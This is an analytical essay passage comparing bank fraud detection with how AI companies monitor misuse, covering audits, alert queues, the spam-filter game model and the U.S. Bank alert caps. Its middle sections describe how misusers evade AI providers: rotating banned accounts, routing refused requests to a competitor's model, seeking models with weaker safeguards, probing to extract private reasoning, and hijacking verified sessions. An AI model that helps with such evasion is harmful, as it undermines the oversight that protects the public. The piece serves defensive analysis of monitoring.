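Qu and colleagues tried to learn from eBay's blocked payments without releasing any. They had a language model write the rule that rewards their fraud-blocking program during training. The rule uses chargebacks for approved payments and relies mainly on the newest risk model's score for blocked ones, although the team had expected the older scores behind the original blocks to matter too. On payments from April to July 2026, the new program had 55% precision at 80% recall, compared with 47% for eBay's existing score. Precision and recall were measured by the amount of money instead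 of the number of payments. The program also beat a version trained only on approved payments by 4.7 points, although at 90% recall that version did better in three of the four months. The test used chargebacks as labels, and blocked payments can't produce them, so the results don't show whether the guesses about blocked payments were right.

### Spending reviews on uncertain cases

A bank can also have investigators review some cases because the labels would help train its model, even if those cases aren't the most likely to be fraud. In this approach, called active learning, the software might pick payments that score near 0.5, where the model is least sure, or payments at random.

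*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 12 million card payments over 60 days. Investigators could check 100 of about 200,000 payments a day, and in the baseline they always checked the 100 riskiest. Replacing five of those with random payments made the alerts significantly less precise, and replacing five with payments the model was uncertain about brought no improvement.

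The reason is that checks of random or uncertain cards find few frauds. Over one 15-day period, 0.13% of all cards were fraudulent, compared with 0.35% of those scoring between 0.49 and 0.51 and 62% of those scoring above 0.99. At those rates, 300 checks of random cards over the whole study would find less than one fraud on average, and 300 checks of uncertain cards would find about one. Carcillo and colleagues attributed this to the rarity of fraud and the small number of checks a real team can spare.

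A change that took much less work did help. Each day they took 1,000 random unreviewed payments, labelled them genuine without checking, and added them to the training data. This raised the precision of the top 100 alerts by 5.84%. In a second experiment that judged cards instead of payments and used the two-classifier method, the gain was 3.21%. Investigators review few ordinary payments, so the added ones give the model more examples of normal spending. But labelling unreviewed payments genuine is also step 3 of the feedback loop. If thieves invent a scheme that nobody has noticed, some of its payments will enter the training data as genuine.

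The study shows the drawbacks of exploration more clearly than its benefits. It compared strategies mainly by the quality of their alerts, and 60 days is a short time to find a new type of fraud and benefit from knowing about it. Earlier work reviewed by Carcillo and colleagues found that a model that queries only uncertain cases can miss changes far from its decision boundary, which random sampling is better at finding.

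### Random audits and their expiry dates

Unlike active learning, a random audit is mainly meant to estimate what the system gets wrong, and any new training examples are a bonus. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) asked how much audit evidence a fraud team needs before it lets software approve or block payments unaided.

Audit labels arrive late, so they always describe the past. Deng proved that without an assumption about how fraud changes, the same audit record is consistent with all of today's automatic decisions being right and with all of them being wrong. Any guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about the speed of change. Deng assumes that today's error rate is at most the audited rate plus an allowance that grows with the average age of the labels.

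Suppose a bank accepts 1% fraud among its automatic approvals and assumes that the rate can rise by at most 0.01 percentage points a day. If its audited labels are 60 days old on average, the rate could have risen by 0.6 points since then, so the audited rate must be below 0.4%, with an additional margin for chance. If the labels are 100 days old, the rate could have risen by a full percentage point, and no number of audits would be enough.

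Deng simulated such audits on three public datasets, two of card payments and one of cryptocurrency transactions. With the allowance set to zero, the method automated 84%, 67% and 81% of decisions, but people still had to review 24%, 46% and 43% of cases. This implies that more than half of the reviews in the last dataset were audits of decisions the software had already made. Reviewers had to do enough audits to avoid delaying automation, but not so many that they used up the time it was meant to save.

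### Auditing stored conversations

Letting a random share of suspected cases through is poorly suited to dangerous AI misuse. A bank that releases a suspicious payment risks a known sum, and $10,000 a month is a modest price for good data. But no AI company could defend answering one in 20 requests for help with a nerve agent. The experiment would also produce little information, because AI companies don't receive chargebacks when an answer turns out to be harmful.

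Unlike a blocked payment, a refused request leaves a full text to review. A company can have reviewers read a random sample of the requests its classifiers refused and weight the results as Manapat did, which gives an estimate of the refusals' precision without answering any of the requests. The sample can't show what people would have done with the answers.

Finding missed misuse means reading accounts that nothing flagged. If m misusers are hidden among N accounts and reviewers read n accounts at random, the chance of finding at least one is very nearly

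1 − (1 − n/N)^m

Setting this probability to 95% gives n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/m)). The provider whose monitor catches 90 of 100 misusers has missed ten among its 10 million accounts. The table shows how many reviews it would need, priced at $20 each as before.

| Accounts audited | Pool | Missed misusers in the pool | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding one | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole service, rare and serious misuse | 10 million | 10 | 2.6 million | $52 million |
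| Whole service, petty scams | 10 million | 15,000 | 2,000 | $40,000 |
| Accounts just under the threshold | 50,000 | 5 | 22,500 | $450,000 |

Random audits need few reviews to measure common misuse, but they are nearly useless for rare misuse. Even the 2.6 million reviews might find only one case, which would suggest about four missed misusers but would be compatible with about 20. Finding no cases in n checks rules out only rates above about 3/n, so a clean audit of only 10,000 accounts could still miss 3,000 misusers.

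The last row assumes that half of the missed misusers scored just below the threshold. Banks, including U.S. Bank, have reviewed samples from just below the threshold to check their money-laundering alerts, a practice known as below-threshold testing. It costs less than a hundredth as much as the random audit because the accounts it covers are 100 times as likely to be misusers. It is a good way to find out whether the threshold is too high, but the feedback loop pushes new kinds of misuse towards the bottom of the ranking, where accounts have no chance of being picked.

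A company could combine the two audits by reading 22,500 accounts below the threshold and another 10,000 from the rest of the service. The second sample would have about a 0.5% chance of including one of the other five misusers. If it did, that account would carry a weight of nearly 1,000, and the estimate of missed misuse would rise from a handful to about 1,000. Stripe ran into the same instability, but here there would be no larger flow of cases to smooth it out.

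The random audit of 2.6 million accounts would expose the conversations of almost 2.6 million innocent people to find two or three misusers. A language model could read the conversations first and pass on only those that look wrong. That would cut the cost and protect privacy, but a model similar to the one behind the monitor may overlook the same accounts the monitor missed. A human or automated reader that recognises only 70% of the misuse it sees would need about 3.7 million reviews instead of 2.6 million.

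Neither kind of audit can find misuse that looks innocent to whoever reads it. An auditor who opened the fake bank's account would see well-written customer-service scripts. Audits would also miss a campaign spread over hundreds of accounts that each look harmless when read alone. They can't cover conversations the company has deleted or never stored. Deng's proof means they also give no assurance about misuse that began after the sampled conversations, unless the company assumes a limit on how fast behaviour changes.

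Evidence from outside the company can fill part of this gap because it doesn't depend on what the monitor flags. Suppose that messaging services, security firms and police identify 20 misusers in a year, and the monitor had flagged eight of them before the tips arrived. Its recall would then be about 40%, with a 95% range of roughly 19% to 64%. Twenty tips are far too few for a precise estimate, but this method requires no extra reading of innocent people's conversations. The estimate covers only the kinds of misuse that outsiders notice, such as scams with angry victims, so it is little help in judging how well the monitor catches someone who is quietly getting help with a weapon.

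## How fraudsters and misusers adapt

Offenders notice which payments fail and which accounts are closed, and then they try something else. Because their behaviour can change quickly, an audit of last month's accounts may be a poor guide to this month.

### Ordinary drift

Behaviour also changes for reasons unrelated to monitoring. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (Lucas, Portier and colleagues, 2019) measured such changes in payments made in shops with Belgian cards from March to May 2015. For every pair of the 92 days, the researchers trained a classifier on 20,000 payments from each day and tested whether it could tell which of the two days another 10,000 payments came from. If it could, people had shopped differently on those days.

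The days fell into four groups that matched the calendar almost perfectly: working days, Saturdays and most Fridays, Sundays and public holidays, and school holidays. Lucas and colleagues then added the type of day to a fraud model's inputs. The model's average precision-recall score, which measures how well it ranks frauds above genuine payments, rose only from 0.199 to 0.204, and the model did worse in two of the five test weeks.

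This is ordinary drift. It comes from customers, who make nearly all the payments, and it would happen even if the bank had no fraud model. An AI provider probably sees similar changes in usage around school exams. Retraining on recent data handles this kind of drift fairly well, because customers aren't trying to evade the model.

Fraudsters and misusers deliberately change their behavior in response to monitoring. If a bank stopped checking payments made abroad, most customers would carry on as before, but thieves would soon start using stolen cards abroad.

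### A game between a filter and a spammer

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled the contest between a classifier and its adversary as a game. They tested their approach on spam but listed fraud detection and counter-terrorism among the fields with the same problem. They argued that methods designed for drift were not enough, because those methods let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier.

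In the model, each case is a list of features x = (x₁, …, xₙ), such as the words in an email. The game has three moves:

1. The defender trains a classifier on cases that nobody has tampered with. Measuring feature i costs the defender Vᵢ, so some features may not be worth measuring.
2. The offender changes malicious cases from x to x′. Changing feature i costs the offender Wᵢ. Getting a case through is worth ΔU more to the offender than having it caught.
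3. The defender works out which changes the offender would make and adjusts the classifier.

The defender also gains or loses from each verdict. In the experiments, it gained 1 point for a correct verdict, lost 1 for letting spam through, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a genuine email.

The classifier is naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up one number for each feature. With + for malicious and − for innocent, the score is

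score(x) = log[P(+)/P(−)] + Σᵢ log[P(xᵢ|+)/P(xᵢ|−)]

The detector flags a case if its score exceeds a threshold that depends on the defender's costs. The offender's best response is to find the cheapest set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold or below, and to make them only if they cost less than the offender gains by not being flagged. A spammer, for example, won't rewrite an email so thoroughly that it no longer sells anything.

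Suppose a thief would make €200 from a payment with a stolen card, but the payment's score is 3 points over the threshold (all figures are invented). The thief can make three changes.

| Change | Cost to the thief | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Buy by day instead of at night | €5 | 1 |
| Choose goods that are harder to resell | €60 | 2 |
| Shop only in the cardholder's home town | €150 | 2.5 |

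The cheapest way to lose 3 points is to make the first two changes, which cost €65 and leave a profit of €135. If the bank improves its model so that the gap is 4 points, the cheapest way costs €210, which is more than the payment is worth, so the thief gives up. A thief who stood to make €400 would still go ahead.

The defender's reply depends on one quantity, the probability that a malicious case looks like x′ after tampering:

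P_A(x′|+) = Σ P(x|+), summed over every x that the offender would turn into x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the offender would send it unchanged. Cases just under the old threshold become more suspicious, because the easiest changes that evade detection tend to leave malicious cases there.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each spam message or replace up to 20 with synonyms. The table shows the results when the filter lost 10 points for each genuine email it blocked.

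| Spam | Filter | Spam missed | Genuine emails blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Ordinary | 94 | 2 |
| Words added | Ordinary | 481 | 2 |
| Words added | Expects tampering | 93 | 0 |
| Synonyms | Ordinary | 408 | 2 |
| Synonyms | Expects tampering | 164 | 1 |

When spammers added twenty words to their emails, the ordinary filter became useless, but a filter that expected the added words recovered completely. It also blocked fewer genuine emails, because spammers now rarely sent unaltered spam, so a genuine email that resembled it was less suspicious than before.

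The two sides then played repeatedly, and in the version with added words they never settled on fixed strategies. Once the filter had learned that certain harmless words were appearing in spam, the spammer stopped using them. The filter then began treating the words as harmless again, and the spammer went back to them. As this cycle repeated, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. A provider that retrains only on its latest cases could make the same mistake and stop detecting old tricks, which misusers could then use again.

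These results are close to a best case for both sides. The model assumes that each side fully knows the other's costs and that the offender knows every detail of the original filter. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that this was unlikely in practice. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of full knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to beat it.

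Real offenders experiment to find what works. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described an AI company that sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract the model's private reasoning, which is valuable for training a rival model. Most attempts failed, and the company built a larger campaign on those that worked. Real offenders can also leave for a service with a weaker filter, which Dalvi and colleagues' spammer cannot do.

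### Chip cards

When chips replaced magnetic stripes on payment cards, they closed one route to fraud but left another open. Card readers receive stripe data unencrypted, so thieves can intercept it and make counterfeit cards (Atlanta Fed, 2025). A chip produces a new code for each payment, which a thief can't reuse. But it gives no protection in card-not-present payments, such as when a buyer types the card number into a website.

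Britain began switching to chip cards in 2002, and many other countries followed. According to the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, card-not-present fraud rates rose significantly in many countries immediately after the switch, because chips had made counterfeiting much harder and thieves moved online.

In 2015, when the United States switched to chip cards, counterfeit cards accounted for 44% of US card fraud and fraudulent use of card numbers for 39%, according to Federal Reserve figures in Digital Transactions' *Counterfeiting's Reign As the King of U.S. Payment Fraud*. Visa, which helped found the chip standard, then reported large falls in counterfeiting. It was 70% lower in September 2017 than in December 2015, according to SecurityWeek, which concluded that fraudsters had simply shifted to online payments and account takeovers. By March 2018 counterfeiting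 had fallen by as much as 75%, according to Fox Business' *Why U.S. Counterfeit Credit Card Fraud Is Down 75%*, but by only 46% across all US merchants. The larger figure probably describes shops with chip readers, and some counterfeiters may have moved to shops without them.

Central-bank figures for debit cards are less encouraging. US debit payments travel over either dual-message networks, which approve and settle a payment in separate messages, or single-message networks, which do both in one. In *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, Hayashi (2025) found that on dual-message networks, the counterfeit fraud rate did not fall after the change and the overall fraud rate for in-person payments rose. Card issuers also lost less to this fraud, while merchants and cardholders lost more.

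One reason is that American cards kept their magnetic stripes, which thieves could still copy. The share of in-person U.S. credit and ordinary debit card payments made by chip grew from under 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, according to the Kansas City Fed. By then, chips handled almost all such payments in western Europe and several other regions.

On single-message networks, most of the rise in card-not-present fraud came before chip cards arrived. According to the Kansas City Fed, such fraud rose from 2.1 cents per $100 in 2013 to 8.5 cents in 2015, then by less than 3 cents over the next two years, and fell over the two after that. Comparing 2013 with 2017 would therefore overstate the chips' effect. But these networks provide weak evidence about displacement, since many of them could not handle online payments until the mid or late 2010s.

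The newest figures are in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026), which reports that card-not-present fraud rates kept rising on both dual-message and single-message networks between 2021 and 2023. In-person fraud rates fell on the dual-message networks and rose on the single-message ones.

The pattern fits the thief's calculation in Dalvi and colleagues' model. Many thieves switched to online fraud in countries where chips made cards much more expensive to counterfeit. Thieves in the United States had less reason to switch because the magnetic stripe still worked there.

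### A threshold that everyone knows

A card thief has to guess where a bank's fraud threshold lies, but the $10,000 reporting limit for cash at US banks is public. Someone with $45,000 in cash can stay under it by depositing $9,000 on each of five trips to the bank. Splitting cash to avoid the report is called structuring, and Congress made it a crime in 1986, even if the money was obtained legally.

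Successful structuring produces no cash report, so no one can tell from those reports how common it is. But the bank's own records will show deposits piling up just below the limit. A bank can add up a customer's deposits over several days and file a suspicious activity report if they look like one large sum split up. But an honest restaurant that deposits $9,500 of takings every Friday produces much the same record.

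Some proposals for AI would create a similar limit. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) discusses the Bank Secrecy Act, the 1970 law behind the cash reports, as a possible model for requiring AI companies to keep records. To protect privacy, automated systems might scan only for pre-defined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons, which would greatly reduce surveillance of ordinary users. But if the law listed the signs in detail, careful offenders would avoid them as easily as depositors stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold.

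### Banned users who return

Anthropic's September 2026 report is the fullest public account of how AI misusers adapt, but it covers only operations that Anthropic caught on its own services.

Closing an account often does little by itself. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 false headlines and 300 invented stories in support of a political party. The shooter in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI closed the first.

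Organised groups recover faster. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude in countries where the company does not offer it. A safety classifier had blocked a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Some of the scientists worked at military institutions. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm, and similar research can lead to vaccines. Anthropic banned every account it could link to the platform and had partners shut down the relays carrying its traffic. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform.

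The largest example is a campaign to copy Claude's abilities by distillation. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Some users hid their location because Anthropic does not serve China, Russia or Iran. The users of three Iranian accounts, which Anthropic tied to state propaganda bodies, concealed their origin when they registered. They then repeatedly named their locations, institutions and jobs while talking to Claude, information that thieves rarely give a bank. In another case, freelancers in Russia were writing software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, but eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work and so contained no misuse to find.

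### Moving to other models

A user banned by one company can go to another. The developer of the scientists' platform added a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, wanted to copy American models' skill at cyber tasks and began with Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu's employees eventually abandoned it for an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards weaker.

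Misusers sometimes use several providers for reasons other than escaping monitoring. A Chinese studio behind more than 20 dating apps used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks of April 2026. Another company's small model suggested replies for the real people the studio hired to make the apps seem genuine, and an image model edited the profile pictures. The studio seems to have chosen each model for what it did well. Still, no provider saw the whole scheme, and nothing in the conversations with Claude showed that users were paying to talk to what they thought were people.

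Misusers are hardest to follow when they move to a model that runs on their own computers. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so no company can read the logs or close the account. In Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's software work but not the surveillance. A Chinese researcher who was writing software for jamming radar ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude. A group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets had already built an offline simulation toolkit that didn't need Claude.

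These cases show that serious offenders can get unmonitored tools, but not that monitoring drove anyone to use them. The Malian system already ran on local models when Anthropic banned its builder. A provider can't count the users who leave because of monitoring, since most just stop appearing in its logs.

### Retraining and secrecy

Fraud teams have several ways to make adaptation slower or more expensive, and the most basic is to retrain their models often. If a card issuer retrains daily, a new trick works only until investigators find a few examples and the model learns from them.

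After studying the accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic also extended its probes to cover the behaviour it associated with the most dangerous users. It expected the Bangladeshi operator to return, so it built detectors for that operation's habits. But an AI company's investigators confirm far fewer cases than a bank's do, and a detector based on one operation may flag innocent people who work in a similar way. A Kenyan operator who mass-produced political posts used the same method to advertise shops, and a detector for that method could easily flag honest marketing firms.

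Secrecy denies fraudsters and misusers the knowledge that Dalvi and colleagues' spammer had. Banks rarely publish their rules or thresholds, and AI companies rarely publish their thresholds for investigating an account. Anthropic is fairly open about its cases and has published lists of web addresses and account names that other firms can block. But for biology, it withheld the countries and institutions involved and most of the technical detail. It shared the dating apps' methods for getting past app-store reviews directly with Apple and Google.

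When detection rules are secret, honest users can't tell what might get their account flagged, and they find it hard to contest a decision without knowing the reason. Outsiders can't check whether the rules treat some groups unfairly. Secrecy also becomes less effective as offenders test the system, as the company with 12,000 trial requests did.

### Waiting before acting

If a provider closes an account within a minute of a bad request, the user can guess which request caused it. Closing a month's worth of bad accounts on the same day makes this harder, because each user knows only that something during the month gave them away. Waiting also lets investigators find the rest of a group before its members know anyone is looking.

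Anthropic does a version of this with networks that resell access to Claude. It tries to trace the accounts to one organisation so that it can act against all of them at once. Alibaba's second pool shows why banning only some of the accounts achieves little.

Waiting a month to ban an account might be acceptable for spam, but it would be indefensible during a live break-in, because the offender does damage in the meantime. During the 2025 espionage campaign, when Claude could exploit a weakness within hours, Anthropic banned accounts one by one as it found them.

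Providers can also steer a suspicious answer toward something harmless without telling the user, as Anthropic's system can. This gives an offender less to learn from than a refusal, but it also makes mistakes harder for honest customers to notice. A chemist who is refused can complain or ask elsewhere, while one who gets a vague answer may conclude that the model can't give a better one.

### Identity checks

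In terms of the 2004 model, an identity check raises the cost of changing one feature, the account. Suppose a new account costs $1. The 29 accounts that the Bangladeshi operator used would then cost $29. If a check raises the price of a usable account to $50, they would cost $1,450. A state agency could easily afford that, but someone running a small scam might stop.

Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs that someone is reselling access or working from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans those who fail. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers, but the hypothetical provider with 10 million accounts would still ask roughly 10,000 innocent people a week for identification. That is a milder mistake than closing their accounts, because most of them could clear themselves in a few minutes. Identity checks are hardest on people who lack standard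 documents or have good reason to stay anonymous, such as dissidents and journalists.

Criminals can get around these identity checks. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking group that created verified accounts in bulk on financial exchanges and online marketplaces. The group also hijacked the sessions of real people who had just proved who they were. Criminals with stolen access keys can skip the checks, because the legitimate owner has already passed any checks required. One French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys.

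Anthropic concluded that the only safe approach to the most advanced biological abilities is to restrict them to a programme of trusted users. Its classifiers could not distinguish a therapeutic project on toxins from a harmful one based on the requests, so it wants evidence about the person and the institution. Such a programme would probably suit a university laboratory better than a talented scientist working alone or in a poor country.

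### Sharing signals between firms

A thief who has lost one bank account can open another at a bank that knows nothing about the first. Sharing information makes that harder, and AI companies have begun to share it. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation because OpenAI told it about someone who had returned to OpenAI's service after earlier enforcement. Anthropic shared what it learned about the dating apps with the other AI companies whose models the studio was using. Its investigation of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks the Wagner mercenary group.

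These exchanges depend on companies choosing to share. De Mello Barreto argued for a central reporting system, since banned users can move to other models or use several at once. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find to a national centre, but doesn't require them to look for it. De Mello Barreto warned that a similar rule for AI might discourage monitoring, because companies could avoid having to report misuse by not looking for it.

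When companies share alerts, one company's mistake can follow honest users to other companies. If the hypothetical provider shared all its alerts after a single check, it would give its competitors the names of 90 misusers and 10,000 innocent people. Companies should share only cases that an investigator has confirmed, along with the evidence, so that the recipient can check them against its own logs. This slows sharing, so a group that returns within days may already have new accounts when the warning arrives.

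### What displacement costs the offender

If offenders can return or go elsewhere, monitoring may just move misuse around. The strongest evidence for this comes from the chip cards abroad, the scientists' platform and Alibaba's second pool. But moving also sets offenders back, sometimes by a lot.

Suppose 100 people are trying to carry out an attack with the best available model, and each has a 10% chance of success. Without monitoring, about ten will succeed. If the provider bans all 100 before they succeed, perhaps 20 will give up and 80 will move to a weaker model that gives them a 4% chance. About three will then succeed, so harm falls by about two thirds even though most of the offenders just switched models. If the other model were just as good, about eight would succeed, so the benefit of the bans depends mainly on how much worse the alternative is.

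For dangerous biology, weaker models can be considerably less helpful than stronger ones. Anthropic found a researcher in an unsupported country who spent weeks planning experiments to adapt a deadly bird flu virus to mammals. Its classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher used the two weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimated that these gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, far less than a stronger model would have. That is the company's own estimate, and the researcher still found the weaker models useful enough to exchange thousands of messages with them.

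Other offenders lost time or failed to reach their target. Zhipu abandoned Fable for models it would not otherwise have chosen. The Russian-speaking group that mass-produced verified accounts also attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and none worked.

Displacement hurts an ordinary scammer much less. The dating studio was already using a small model to suggest replies, and many models can write a plausible love letter. For such a scammer, the cost of replacing accounts probably matters more than any loss of ability.

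Offenders who move to unmonitored models may also lose less ability in the future. Alibaba used the exchanges it copied to help train its Qwen models, many of which it has released with open weights. Anthropic's research found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, while Claude's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, but if the finding holds, offenders will have better unmonitored models to move to.

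When a provider pushes offenders off its service, it also loses sight of them. Anthropic learned what the Malian platform could do because the consultant built it with Claude. The platform's local models now write intelligence dossiers on any phone number the security service chooses, and no AI company can see them.

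## How many alerts investigators can handle

Investigators have to read each alert, so their time limits how many misusers a provider can catch. Suppose each alert takes 20 minutes, which at $60 an hour matches the earlier cost of $20. The provider with 10 million accounts and 100 misusers gets 10,090 alerts a week from a single check. Reading them all would take 3,363 hours, a full working week for 84 people. After a second check, only 181 alerts remain, which two people could read in less than a week.

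Suppose the provider employs ten reviewers who can together read 1,200 alerts a week. If they pick alerts at random from the full queue, they will read 12% of it, including about 11 of the 90 true cases.

| Queue | Alerts a week | Full-time reviewers needed | True cases that ten reviewers reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single check | 10,090 | 84 | 11 |
| Second check, shared mistakes | 2,081 | 17 | 47 |
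| Second check, separate mistakes | 181 | 2 | 81 |

The second check wrongly discards nine true cases, but even in the pessimistic middle row, ten reviewers reach four times as many true cases with it as without it. The table understates how many reviewers the provider needs, because it assumes that they read alerts for 40 hours a week. If meetings, training and holidays cut that to 30 hours, reviewing the full queue takes 112 people.

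The choice of threshold therefore also determines how many investigators are needed. If the team size is fixed, the effective threshold is the lowest score among the alerts investigators read, whatever the software's setting.

Hiring the 84 people would cost the provider about $10.5 million a year at $60 an hour, which a large AI company could afford. But each investigator would read 120 alerts a week to find about one misuser, and would look through the private conversations of the other 119 people.

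### Precision among the cases people can read

Reviewers find many more true cases if they start with the highest-scoring alerts. Fraud teams therefore measure a monitor by precision at k, the share of true cases among the k highest-scoring alerts, where k is the number the team can read in a day. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used a measure of this kind, card precision, with k set to 100 cards a day.

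If 60 of the provider's misusers are among its top 1,200 alerts, precision at 1,200 is 5%, and the ten reviewers find 60 misusers instead of 11. The 5% looks low partly because the service has only 100 misusers, so precision at 1,200 can't exceed 8.3%. A provider should therefore also report the share of all misusers who appear in the top k alerts, which here is 60%.

Measures that cover the whole ranking can favour the wrong monitor. Suppose monitor A puts 60 misusers in the top 1,200 and scatters the other 40 at random among the 10 million accounts. Monitor B puts only 20 in the top 1,200 but the other 80 in the top 100,000. The chance that a random misuser outranks a random innocent user is about 80% for A and 99.6% for B. Yet ten reviewers would catch three times as many misusers with A, because they can check only the top 1,200 accounts.

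The last alert the team reads also shows whether the team is big enough. The cost rule set the threshold for reviewing a suspected scam at a 1% probability. If the team stops at the 1,200th alert and that alert still has a 4% probability of being a scam, the next few hundred are probably worth reading too, and hiring another reviewer would save more than it costs.

### Backlogs

When alerts arrive faster than reviewers can read them, the unread ones accumulate. If 1,300 alerts arrive each week and reviewers can read 1,200, the backlog grows by 100 a week and reaches 5,200 after a year. Reviewers who work in order of arrival would then open each alert about a month after the monitor raised it. A provider that deletes logs after thirty days would start losing conversations before anyone had read them, unless it kept flagged ones for longer.

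If investigators read the newest alerts first, their work stays current, but they may never reach the older ones. The provider then reviews fewer alerts, as it would with a higher threshold, but without having chosen to, and it misses the oldest alerts instead of the lowest-risk ones.

Queues also form when the team has enough capacity on average, because alerts arrive unevenly. For one reviewer, with alerts arriving at random and review times varying widely around 20 minutes, the average wait is

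20 minutes × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that alerts take up. The wait is 80 minutes at 80%, more than six hours at 95%, and 33 working hours at 99%. A manager who keeps reviewers fully occupied will therefore have slow reviews.

Deng's audit simulations show that the workload can be uneven. In the Brussels card data, people had to check 46% of payments on average, but in at least one hour in twenty they had to check every payment, typically because too few audit results had arrived to justify automating anything. A team able to check half of all payments would have fallen short in 41% of hours. The online payments were steadier, and a team sized for 30% of them would have fallen short on 9% of days. Deng did not model shifts or queues, so the simulations leave out the work a real team would carry over from a busy hour to the next.

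### The alert cap at U.S. Bank

U.S. Bank, one of the largest banks in the United States, spent years limiting its money-laundering alerts to the number its staff could review. The *Statement of Facts* by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York gives the fullest account. The bank's parent company accepted it as accurate when it settled criminal charges in 2018.

The bank began using monitoring software called SearchSpace in 2004. One part of it scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. On the vendor's advice, the bank set it to produce a fixed number of alerts instead of every alert above a certain level of risk. The bank cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though it had grown. The other part was a set of 22 rules, called queries, and the bank capped alerts from the six that produced the most. In internal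 memos, the bank usually justified the monthly cuts by arguing that queries were more likely to find suspicious activity. That was a fair reason to move investigators onto queries, but it doesn't explain why the bank capped the queries too.

For much of this period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. In June 2013 its queries on wire transfers flagged over 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

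Staff described the limits as a risk in documents from as far back as 2005, because the limits increasingly depended on staffing. In December 2009 the officer in charge of anti-money-laundering work told the chief compliance officer that the team expected to file 47% more suspicious activity reports than in 2007, with 15.6% more staff. He called the staff "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting about hiring. He got no answer and asked again in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two investigators.

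He had strong evidence from below-threshold testing. By October 2009 investigators had read 47 alerts that had just missed the cut-off and filed reports on 17 of them, or 36%, though his memo gave the rate as 26%. In the year to November 2011 the rate averaged between 30% and 80% on the four queries the bank tested.

These rates imply that the bank put a low value on reports. A bank that stops reading when the next alert still has a 36% chance of leading to a report is acting as if a report were worth less than the time it takes to read three alerts. At 80%, reading the next alert would be worthwhile even if a report were worth only slightly more than the 20 minutes or few hours that reading takes.

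The bank stopped the tests in about April 2012 instead of hiring more people or lowering the thresholds. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of these customers would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The employee who came up with this argument admitted that it relied on a small sample, and fewer than half of the customers in it had crossed.

A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the monthly limit. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with fixed score thresholds chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly total stayed between 380 and 610. The caps on queries remained until 2014.

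The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) described another restriction in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). An account that had set off a query could not set off another for 90 days, even if the first alert had led to a report. A review of three queries in 2013 concluded that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that were worth investigating.

The bank hid the caps from its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, whose examiner had repeatedly warned against basing the amount of monitoring on the number of staff. When new managers drafted a presentation for the chief executive that mentioned the caps, the former compliance chief, who still oversaw the programme, removed the references. In early 2014 a new examiner, who had once worked at the bank, found evidence of the caps.

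Under a 2015 agreement with the regulator, the bank reviewed the six months before it began to fix its monitoring. The review produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 more reports, covering transactions worth about $719 million. Some of these alerts and reports resulted from the bank's failure to monitor Western Union transfers by non-customers, rather than from the caps. FinCEN attributed 1,528 of the late reports, covering $318 million, to suppressed alerts.

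About 9% of the look-back alerts led to a report, compared with 36% in the early below-threshold tests. If the scores ranked alerts sensibly, the yield should fall as scores drop further below the cut-off, though the look-back also covered kinds of activity that the tests had not. If each look-back alert had taken an hour (an invented figure), clearing them within those six months would have required about 23 more investigators, nearly doubling the team.

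*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* describes a penalty of $528 million, and FinCEN required another $70 million. A Federal Reserve penalty brought the total to $613 million, enough to pay 1,000 extra investigators $100,000 a year for the six years from 2009 to 2014. By the time of the settlement, the bank had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts.

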